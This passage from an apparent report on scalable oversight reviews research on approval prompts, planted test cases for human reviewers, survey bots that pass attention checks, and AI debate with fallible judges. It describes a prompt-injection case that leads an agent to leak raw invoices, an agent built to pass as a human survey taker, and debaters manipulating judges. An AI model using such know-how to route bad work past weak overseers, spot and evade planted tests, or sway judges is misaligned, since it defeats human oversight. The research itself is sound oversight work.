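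She was not incompetent. She had passed a training programme of at least three weeks that included dummies stepping into the road, and Uber had given her a performance award a few months earlier. The NTSB found no evidence of tiredness or drugs.

Several of Uber's decisions had made inattention likely, and others made it more dangerous:

- She had driven the same route 73 times in self-driving mode.
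- About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second person from its test cars, which let it run more of them. The remaining operator also had to log events on a tablet.
- A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had ever checked hers, although occasional checks had caught 18 other operators using their phones in under a year.
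- Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar might interfere with the test system. When Uber's own software detected an emergency, it held back hard braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms, and did not alert the operator during that second.

To keep operators alert, Uber required them to hold their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. Supervisors rarely looked at the video, so they were unlikely to notice when an operator stopped doing this.

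The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor oversight as a contributing factor. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, argues that this gets the emphasis wrong, since so many uneventful laps made a loss of vigilance inevitable. The operator still chose to stream a show, and most people would hold her partly responsible for that. But Green's point is more useful to someone designing the next oversight scheme, because a different operator would have had the same repetitive route, empty passenger seat and unwatched camera.

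An agent that waits for its user's approval is safer than this car in one respect, because it does nothing while the user watches television. It loses that advantage when the user turns off the approval prompts.

### Fewer requests

Users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, which suggests asking them to make fewer, larger decisions. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, and users can compare a plan with what they wanted. But people often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% figure shows that they are engaged but does not show that they would notice something dangerous. The agent may also do something that was not in the plan.

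Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested two ways of reducing the number of approval prompts. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass. One group was asked to approve or reject every action. For another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The last group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

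| | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model decides what to ask about | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Having fewer prompts did not make people more careful with those that remained. People with standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. People who were asked to approve every action let through 40% of the same seven unrequested actions. The group with the model did no better either, even though unrequested actions were no longer rare. They made up seven of every ten prompts in that group, compared with seven of 18 for people asked about every action.

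The experiment has some weaknesses as a test of attention. Sessions included about two minutes of decision time, probably too little for a habit to form. Yan also assigned some late recruits to the standing-rules group instead of choosing their group at random. Some of the approvals may have been deliberate, since all 31 people with standing rules who were asked if the assistant could call the airport to confirm a flight said yes.

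### Better requests

Changing what an approval request shows has stronger support. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so even an attentive user would have no reason to refuse.

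They gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of the approval request. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the request showed | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s |
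| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s |

In the last version, the request shows the user's restriction and a statement that the attachment contains material from the raw invoices on the same screen. Most of the improvement came from providing the information at all. The extra benefit of spelling out the consequence is uncertain and, with 20 people per version, could be zero. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people missed 7 of 30 cases both with the log and with the consequence spelled out.

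Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that habit would be a bigger problem if harmful requests were rare. Their best version takes about 17 seconds longer than a short description, which adds up to 28 minutes a day for someone who gets 100 requests. Nobody has shown that people would keep reading it for months. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) similarly notes that tests of Magentic-UI, a research system, do not show that supervision with many approvals stays effective over long periods or at high volume.

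### Rotation and active answers

There is less evidence for rotating reviewers. If the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment was due to fatigue, replacing the reviewer every 50 prompts would at best restore detection to 17%. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two. It also brought back the second person and installed a camera that chimes and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The NTSB thought the second person and the camera had begun to fix the problem. But it is impossible to tell how much each change helped, because Uber introduced them all together, and on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

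A request can also require the user to do more than click "allow". The user might have to type the name of the database that the agent wants to delete, or choose which of three descriptions matches the command. None of the approval experiments above tried this, but in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the general idea on people who got advice from an AI. Their designs made people think before relying on the AI, for example by having them decide for themselves first. These designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did. However, people disliked the most effective designs, and those who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited more, which is a drawback when the purpose is to protect against the weakest overseer.

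According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has suggested other remedies for automation bias, such as showing users how confident the AI is and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammography experiment tested neither of these.

None of these changes would stop an overseer who is determined to approve everything. Hossain and colleagues also tested a safeguard that needs no human attention, in which the software that traces where an agent's files came from can block actions by itself. With this safeguard, successful attacks against one agent fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, and the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100. These results depended on a complete record of what the agent had done. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every uncertain action cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%.

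## Testing the overseers with planted cases

Anthropic showed each of its testers one dangerous command, which was enough to estimate the group's miss rate but not to find its weakest member. Finding that person requires testing each tester many times on cases with known answers. Such cases are called planted cases or golden questions when they are mixed into someone's ordinary work.

A tester collects good and bad cases, decides the correct verdict on each, and mixes them into the overseers' queue. Each overseer's miss rate is the share of planted bad cases they approve, and their false alarm rate is the share of planted good cases they reject. When overseers approve an AI agent's commands, the product can display a planted command without running it, as in Anthropic's experiment.

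Retraining may help an overseer who scores low because of incompetence, but not one who knows the job and doesn't look at the cases. Removing the overseer works for both, unless the person returns on a borrowed account. A gentler option is to give the person's verdicts less weight.

Planted cases can make those weights much more accurate. In the earlier example where three raters pasted in a chatbot's answers, the Dawid-Skene method gave them more weight than two careful raters, and the panel was right 70% of the time. Planted cases would show each rater's real accuracy. With log-odds weights based on those figures, the two careful raters would outvote the other three whenever they agreed with each other. If the careful raters' errors are independent of each other and of the chatbot's, the panel would be right about 94% of the time.

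### How many cases it takes

Planted cases expose very bad reviewers quickly. In the earlier pool of 50, one reviewer missed 60% of bad cases and each of the others missed 5%. Suppose a manager gives every reviewer 20 planted bad cases and flags anyone who misses five or more. The weak reviewer has a 0.03% chance of avoiding the flag, and there is about a 12% chance that at least one of the other 49 is flagged through bad luck.

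It takes more cases to show that someone is good. A person with miss rate *p* gets through *n* planted bad cases without a miss with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

An overseer who misses 5% of planted cases has a 4.8% chance of catching all 59 in a test. Anyone with a higher miss rate is even less likely to catch them all, so an overseer who does has a miss rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate of at most 1% with the same confidence requires catching all of 299 cases.

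The more people a manager tests, the more likely it is that someone will pass by luck. If 100 people each missed 5% of bad cases, about five of them would catch all 59 planted cases. To be 95% confident about all 100 people at once, the manager can allow each person only a 0.05% chance of passing by luck, which requires testing each person on 149 cases.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Cases for one person | Cases each for 10 people | Cases each for 100 people |
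|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 104 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 528 | 757 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 | 7,598 |

Careful people will often fail a test that allows no misses. Someone who misses only 1% of bad cases has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 59. A test that allows one miss needs 93 cases to support the same 5% limit, but it reduces that person's chance of failing to 24%.

If every reviewer in the pool passes, an AI system that could send all its bad work to the weakest one would get at most 5% of it through, compared with 60% in the original pool. This limit holds only for work that resembles the planted cases, and only while the reviewers stay as careful as they were during the test.

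### Rare dangers and short stays

When real dangers are rare, testing people on those alone takes too long. A user whose agent asks permission 100 times a day, with one dangerous request in a thousand, would need 590 days to see the 59 dangerous requests required for a 5% limit. Planting two a day would reduce that to 30 days, and a 1% limit would take 150 days. Planting more each day would shorten the test but make the queue less like real work.

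Even two planted dangers a day outnumber real ones by 20 to one. The test therefore measures how well the user does when about 2% of requests are dangerous. If the planting stops once the user has passed, dangers become rare again, and the user will probably miss a larger share of them.

If raters come and go quickly, they may never all finish the test. For a rater who leaves after 500 labels, 59 planted cases would make up 12% of the work, and 299 would make up 60%. Testing only the people who seem likely to be unreliable can't reduce the number of planted cases much, because personal traits hardly predict who will be inconsistent. In a small team, each person needs somewhat fewer cases, but there may be nobody to replace someone who fails.

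Results also go out of date. Attention can fall during a session, so a test given only in the morning may overstate how well someone who works until evening performs. And if the weakest reviewer differs from subject to subject, one overall score isn't enough. Testing a single reviewer to the 5% limit in each of 50 subjects would take 2,950 planted cases, and more to allow for chance.

### Choosing the questions

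Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good planted question has an answer that is certain and looks like the rest of the work. Their example of a question without a certain answer is a choice between two similar answers about the history of the bed. A rater who picks either one could be reading carefully or guessing.

To find suitable questions in a large dataset, they use a reward model to select the pairs where it is most confident about which answer people would prefer. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. They suggest having human experts check the selection, which seems wise, since a wrong answer key would penalise raters who answered correctly.

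One study tested planted questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person answered nine questions by choosing the safer of two answers, and two of the questions were planted. For half of the participants, the planted questions looked ordinary. The other half got the same two questions with an added instruction to pick a particular answer, a common attention check in surveys.

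| Type of planted question | Accuracy on the other questions if they passed both | If they failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good raters from bad ones slightly better, but with 45 people per version, the difference could easily be chance. Two questions are also far too few to judge a rater, because someone guessing at random would pass both a quarter of the time, and those who failed still got four-fifths of the other questions right.

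Liu and colleagues recommend a few dozen to a hundred planted questions, partly because raters can work together to identify a small set. If everyone gets the same planted questions but different ordinary ones, raters can spot the planted ones by looking for the questions they have in common.

### Paying raters to pay attention

Developers can also use planted questions to decide what raters earn. In a simple version of the model that Liu and colleagues analyse, a rater judges a share θ of cases properly and flips a coin on the rest. The developer can't observe θ, so it estimates θ from *n* planted questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is above a pass mark. The rater knows the rules and chooses θ to best balance expected pay against effort.

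If a rater's effort were fixed at some level above the pass mark, the chance of failing them by mistake would fall exponentially as *n* grew. But a more accurate test also lets the rater ease off until they are only just above the mark. The developer therefore does worse than it would if it could see effort directly, and the shortfall shrinks only in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Increasing the number of planted questions from 59 to about 180 would halve it. Liu and colleagues prove that no pass-or-fail bonus can improve on this rate in general.

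The earlier paper *How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu and colleagues, finds that paying raters in proportion to their score works better than paying them for reaching a pass mark. Every extra correct answer earns the same amount, so raters have no reason to ease off as they near a threshold. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and Liu and colleagues prove that no payment scheme can achieve a better rate. They illustrate this with simulations but do not test it on paid raters.

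The same scheme can replace known answers with repeated questions and pay raters for giving the same verdict both times. This version needs no answer key, but a rater who always picked the longer answer would earn full pay.

Both results assume that the developer knows how much raters dislike effort and financial risk. The model also treats coin-flipping as the only fault a rater can have. A rater with θ = 1 chooses as attentive people in general would, even if most of them are wrong. The guarantee therefore covers inattentive raters who respond to money, but not raters who try hard and lack the knowledge, or raters whose reason to give a bad verdict outweighs the bonus.

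### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have used planted cases for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was fake, and the system records how many of these each screener catches. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they can resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

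There is some evidence that the practice improves detection as well as measuring it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with those that did not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But performance data from the system are classified, so outside researchers can't easily check how large or lasting the benefit is.

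Becker and colleagues tested the same idea in four laboratory experiments. Students looked for a T among Ls or, in later experiments, for either a T or an O among similar shapes. Each target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. In one block of trials, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a target.

In the last experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets. When an ordinary display contained that letter, students found it 70.5% of the time without planting and 78.9% of the time with planting. For the other letter, the rise from 66.9% to 69.9% could have been chance. False alarms stayed rare. The planted displays helped even when students got no feedback on them, so Becker and colleagues think the planting worked mainly by making the target seem more common.

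The improvement did not spread to kinds of target that were never planted. When all the planted targets were one letter, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain why. A company that planted only commands to delete databases might therefore make its staff better at catching those, but no better at noticing a leaked password.

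These were simple letters, and even the ordinary targets were far more common than bombs in luggage. Becker and colleagues leave open whether planting a variety of weapons would make people better at spotting weapons in general.

### Recognising the test

Planted cases also have to be convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport, and the screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Some images showed a threat passing through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others a gun lying on top of a small purse, where nobody would try to hide one. The screeners considered 65% of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag.

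Screeners at this airport missed 12% of projected threats on average. If they caught every unrealistic one, they would have missed about 18% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues also think that scores on projected threats probably overstate how well screeners would detect real ones. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also do better on a separate certification test.

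A comparison is enough for choosing whom to retrain, but a worst-case guarantee requires the miss rate itself. The same problem would arise with an agent's requests. A planted command to delete a customer database would stand out in a project that has no database, and a reviewer who rejected only requests like that could pass the test while approving everything else without reading it.

### When a machine takes the test

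A rater can also pass by letting an AI system answer. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that fills in online surveys. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini with a prompt of about 500 words. It kept to an invented identity, remembered its earlier answers, and imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

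Westwood ran 20 attention checks 300 times each, and the agent passed 99.8% of the time. Questions designed to expose a machine did little better. When asked to do things that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly or writing a program in Fortran, the agent declined 97.7% of the time.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing isolated checks is much easier than going undetected on an established survey panel. Platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch track each participant's identity, devices and behaviour over time, and look for suspicious patterns across surveys. Westwood did not test the agent against these defences, and withheld the code that others would need to do so. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. They posted the reply themselves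 after the journal that had published Westwood's study rejected it.

Their objection is fair, and careless or dishonest people may still be the bigger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Leib Litman, a cofounder of CloudResearch, investigated survey accounts that looked automated. When his team invited the account owners to video interviews, real people appeared, many of whom spoke little English and were answering surveys for money. The article also cites a 2026 preprint in which verified humans failed tests for AI about 2% of the time. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older platform with weaker checks. Failing such a test doesn't prove that an AI answered, but the gaps suggest that even well-managed panels include some participants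 who are not what they claim to be.

The reply is less reassuring for AI oversight than for opinion polls. To swing a poll, an attacker has to get many fake participants onto a panel. A rater who wants to save effort already has a genuine account with a good history and only has to give the questions to a chatbot. Westwood wants survey companies to prove that their participants are real, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, but this rater is a real person and would pass that check.

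Planted questions chosen by a reward model are especially weak here. They are the questions that one AI model is most confident about and usually gets right, so another will probably find them easy.

### Errors that nobody thought to plant

Planted cases test reviewers only on errors that someone knew to look for. If a medical answer contains a mistake that only a pharmacist would notice, and the person writing the answer key is not a pharmacist, the answer may go into the test labeled as correct. Every reviewer who approves it gets credit, and when the one pharmacist in the pool rejects it, the rejection is scored as a false alarm.

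Training a model can make planted cases less representative of the answers reviewers have to judge. In an earlier example, reviewers missed 18% of a model's bad answers before training and 50% after one round of it, because a larger share of the remaining flaws were subtle. Testing the reviewers with planted cases from the original model would still have shown a miss rate of 18%.

Even with a correct answer key, individual scores don't show whether reviewers fail on the same cases. Reviewers in the two panels of five compared earlier would get about the same scores, because each is wrong 10% of the time, even though one panel makes independent errors and the other shares a blind spot covering 5% of cases.

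Giving everyone in a panel the same planted cases and comparing their answers would show whether their errors are shared or independent. In the panel with the shared blind spot, a set of 59 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one that falls in the blind spot, and all five raters would get that case wrong. If their errors were independent, all five would fail on only one case in 100,000. The drawback is that raters who compare notes can recognise shared cases more easily.

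This comparison still depends on somebody knowing the right answers. A test can reveal a blind spot that its authors share only if the answers come from something other than the judgement of similar people, such as running a program or checking a scan against a later biopsy. Answers like that are much harder to get for a question such as whether a research plan is sound.

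## What experiments show about fallible debate judges

Debate is meant to help a judge who could not find the right answer alone, so its value depends on how often real judges side with the honest debater. Early experiments gave conflicting results. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) showed people one argument for each of two answers about a long text they hadn't read. The arguments didn't help them answer correctly. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and found the same result. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) allowed longer debates between people who could quote from the text. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in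 consultancy, where the judge hears a single expert argue for one answer, which is wrong half of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, there was no difference between debate and consultancy. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people judging debates between AI models were right 88% of the time, compared with 78% in consultancy and 60% with no help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) tested AI judges on nine tasks. The judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where debaters and judge had the same information, the results were mixed.

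A quotation from a hidden text gives the judge a missing fact. It is harder to help a judge who has the facts but lacks the skill to use them, or who starts the debate with a false belief.

### Judges who start out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, made sure that about half of their judges started with a false belief, and hid no text from them. They analysed answers from 507 people recruited online, each asked about one of ten scientific or technological subjects. Someone who got supersonic aircraft, for example, first said whether humans had managed to build aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about the United States in the 1970s: that it banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it supported research into them and later lost interest. After reading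 a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, they chose again. People in the consultancy group questioned a single AI instead.

| | Right before | Right after | Confidence before and after (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |

The debates corrected 19 people and misled 4. Consultancy corrected 16 and misled 18, yet it raised people's confidence more than debate did.

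The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate, because this group started well below 50% and so had more mistakes to correct. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three groups, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The debates led 58 people to correct a wrong answer and 25 to abandon a right one, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. But a judge who is right 58.6% of the time is still a poor overseer.

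The average also conceals a large gap. After the debate, people who had started with the true general belief were right 70.2% of the time, and those who had started with the false one were right 44.4% of the time. The overall figure of 57.6% therefore depends on the mix of people. If a share *q* of judges start with the true belief, and these rates hold, accuracy is

$$44.4\% + 25.8\% \times q$$

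In every human experiment, the people who started with the false belief ended up right at most 48% of the time. An AI system would have the best chance of deceiving these judges on a subject that most of them already misunderstood.

These groups had only 47 and 45 members, so the rates are rough, and neither group's improvement is statistically significant on its own. People who know whether supersonic aircraft exist may also know more about aviation, so the belief itself may explain only part of the gap.

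Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction on one question would carry over to another on the same subject. They showed 89 people a debate on the first question, then asked them the second. Participants were right 58.4% of the time, about the same as the first group but not clearly better than guessing.

### Votes, discussion and confidence

To test voting, Carro and colleagues grouped 216 of the participants into 72 panels of three after the experiment ended. The members of each panel had read the same debate and had cast their votes before any discussion. The researchers combined these votes in two ways, first by simple majority and then by giving more weight to members who reported more confidence.

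| General belief held by most members at the start | Majority vote, before and after debate | Confidence-weighted vote, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| True (36 panels) | 66.7% → 83.3% | 72.2% → 86.1% |
| False (36 panels) | 19.4% → 41.7% | 19.4% → 44.4% |
| All 72 panels | 43.1% → 62.5% | 45.8% → 65.3% |

The confidence-weighted panels were the most accurate human judges in the study, but were still wrong about a third of the time. Their lead over simple majorities came from two of the 72 panels, so it may well be due to chance.

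Most of the improvement came from the debates rather than the voting. Three independent judges who are each right 58.6% of the time would reach the right majority verdict 62.8% of the time, almost exactly the rate the simple majorities achieved. Larger panels might do better, but only on questions where most members are more likely to be right than wrong. When most members of a panel started with the false belief, its majority did worse than chance.

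Carro and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy from discussion. They put 127 people into small-group text chats for three to ten minutes, each with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy went from 63.0% before the chat to 62.2% after it, as six people corrected a mistake and seven gave up a right answer. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people talked with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change small enough to be chance, and they also became more confident.

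A developer could instead keep only the verdicts that judges feel sure about. When Carro and colleagues kept verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy among people who had read a debate rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts passed. This may be a reasonable trade for training data, since a developer can throw away doubtful labels. It is less useful when an agent is waiting for permission, because somebody still has to decide the remaining 72.4% of cases.

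Filtering verdicts by confidence also works only while more confident verdicts are more likely to be correct. Consultancy and discussion both raised judges' confidence without raising their accuracy. Training that rewarded debaters for winning confident verdicts would encourage them to find arguments with the same effect.

### Rhetorical tricks

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested debaters that, unlike those in the previous experiment, were sometimes instructed to manipulate the judge. AI models argued over who was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions, with one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement. Different versions added extra words, used professional-sounding jargon, relied on logical fallacies, or tried to fix the judge's attention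 on an early piece of information.

Each of the 369 participants read one debate, without having read the story, and named the guilty person. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A judge who would otherwise choose each side half the time would thus choose the side that used them about 59% of the time.

If the effect were the same size for the judges in the study by Carro and colleagues, a dishonest debater using such tricks against an honest one would lower their accuracy from 57.6% to about 49%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and very different questions.

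The 8.6 points measure the effect of manipulation that had already worked on AI judges. Before the human study, the researchers tested every rewritten debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one switched to the manipulative side and none switched away from it. An unselected set of tricks would probably have had a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would involve a similar selection, because training also keeps whatever works on the judge.

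No single trick had a statistically significant effect. The estimated effects ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for padding, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. The experiment is decent evidence that manipulation as a whole works, but it doesn't show which kind a designer should forbid.

Only one side was manipulative in each debate. In training, both debaters would have the same incentive to use tricks. The effects of equally manipulative debaters' tricks might cancel out, but only if the tricks helped a false case no more than a true one.

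About 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had been manipulative. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, while everyone else had chosen it 63% of the time. Noticing a trick may help people resist it. However, participants answered this question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because the honest side always went first in two stories and always second in the other two, and the second pair may just have been harder. Differences between stories may also explain why people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time and others 46%, since that evidence may have pointed more clearly to the culprit in some stories.

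### Mainstream and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already hold strong opinions. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. One copy of GPT-4o argued for each claim and another argued against it, both citing sources, and the judge could question them between rounds. For comparison, the same pool of people judged claims with help from a single AI adviser.

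| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy | Debate's lead in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. The groups differed in how they responded to the single adviser, which made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics slightly more accurate. Debate's overall lead of ten points over the adviser therefore describes neither group well, and its lead among sceptics was small enough to be chance.

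Most of the harm occurred when the adviser was wrong and the judge had started out right. Mainstream judges kept their right answer in only 39.5% of these sessions, while sceptics kept theirs in 60.9%. Holding mainstream views did not make people safer overseers here, perhaps because those judges were more willing to trust an adviser who cited sources. Adding an opponent protected mainstream judges, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions.

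These sceptics did much better than the people in the study by Carro and colleagues who started with a false belief. The likely reason is that general distrust of official COVID-19 advice doesn't settle whether one kind of mask is better than another. By contrast, someone who thinks supersonic aircraft have never existed is bound to have trouble with a question about banning them.

### Looking for the worst judge

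Results for belief groups are still averages over many people. Finding out how bad the worst judge was requires many verdicts from each person, and the two largest human studies collected only one. If a group is right 57.6% of the time, every member could be slightly more accurate than a coin flip, or 57.6% of members could be right on every debate and the rest wrong on every debate. No reanalysis could distinguish these cases with only one verdict per person. Similarly, the 8.6-point shift towards manipulative debaters could mean that every judge is swayed a little, or that about one judge in six always sides with the manipulative debater.

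The studies also removed many of the people who would have made the worst judges. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 participants and dropped those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, plus some at random to balance the groups. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* excluded 31 of 400 people for failing a question about the story or reading implausibly fast. Khan and colleagues started with 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 12 of the 19 participants belonged to a university debating team. Excluding careless people makes sense when testing whether debate can work at all, but the results then describe attentive judges. A company using debate would have to screen its judges just as strictly to expect similar accuracy.

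Some of the existing data could reveal more. In the COVID-19 study, about 51 people judged roughly nine debates each. With so few debates each, ranking them by raw score would be misleading. If all 51 were right 70% of the time, about five would still get four or fewer out of nine. A better approach is to estimate how much judges differ as a group. Rahman and colleagues already fitted models with a separate term for each participant. In simplified form, judge *i* is right with probability *p*, where

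$$\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a + u_i$$

Here *a* describes a typical judge, and *u* is how far this judge is above or below that level. If the typical judge is right 70% of the time and *u* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a judge at the fifth percentile is right 51% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1, that judge is right only 31% of the time and would usually side with a dishonest debater. The study's main results compare belief groups and levels of confidence, but the data are public, so anyone could estimate this spread.

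Michael and colleagues also published their debates, and each of their participants could judge many. In a third of the mistakes, the judge had ended the debate too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the other side had no chance to reply. It would be useful to know whether a few impatient people made most of these mistakes. If so, requiring a minimum number of rounds might help the weakest judges a good deal and inconvenience the others only slightly. For Khan and colleagues' study, the most useful figures would be the error rates of the nine people who weren't selected.

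A new experiment could measure each judge's accuracy directly. If each judge sees 40 debates and must get at least 26 right to pass, a judge who guesses has a 4% chance of passing, and one who is right 70% of the time has a 19% chance of failing. The COVID-19 debates took about 11 minutes each, so at that length the test would take more than seven hours per person.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

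AI judges can sit through thousands of debates, which makes it possible to rate each one separately. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had a range of language models judge and argue against one another, and gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the judge's rating is *J* and the debaters' is *D*, the chance that the judge gets the right answer is

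$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(D-J)/400}}$$

A judge who is 200 points ahead is right 76% of the time. This falls to 64% with a lead of 100 points and to 50%, the same as guessing, with no lead.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. More capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge in a debate. This is encouraging because it suggests an opponent can neutralise a persuasive liar. It also means success depends almost entirely on the judge, so an incompetent judge remains a problem however good the debaters are.

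"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates that debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the debaters are 400 Elo points more capable than the judge. At that gap, people comparing answers on Chatbot Arena would prefer the stronger model's about 91% of the time. The estimate already allows for intermediate steps, in which each model oversees a slightly stronger one. It is also an extrapolation, since the most capable model in the study was only 274 points ahead of the least capable. The experiments used 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one of the four, a judge's general ability made little difference.

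Reading a debate makes some weak judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues showed their debates to several AI models as well as to people. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A developer who averaged the two would see a drop of about 10 percentage points and could miss that one judge had improved while the other had become much less accurate.

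Panels of AI judges also discussed the debates, after some members were instructed to hold the true general belief and others the false one. In panels of seven copies of the same model, the minority tended to give in, and did so more often when it was right. Minority members with the true belief abandoned the right answer in 16.5% of cases, while those with the false belief adopted it in 8.6%. In panels that mixed different models and gave them different personal backgrounds, minority members abandoned the right answer in 11.1% of cases and adopted it in 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

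Forcing panels of three identical models to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Many human committees also talk until they agree, and if people behave like these models, the one member who has spotted the problem may be talked out of it. However, instructing a model to believe something only crudely imitates human conviction, and the people in this study hardly changed their answers during discussion.

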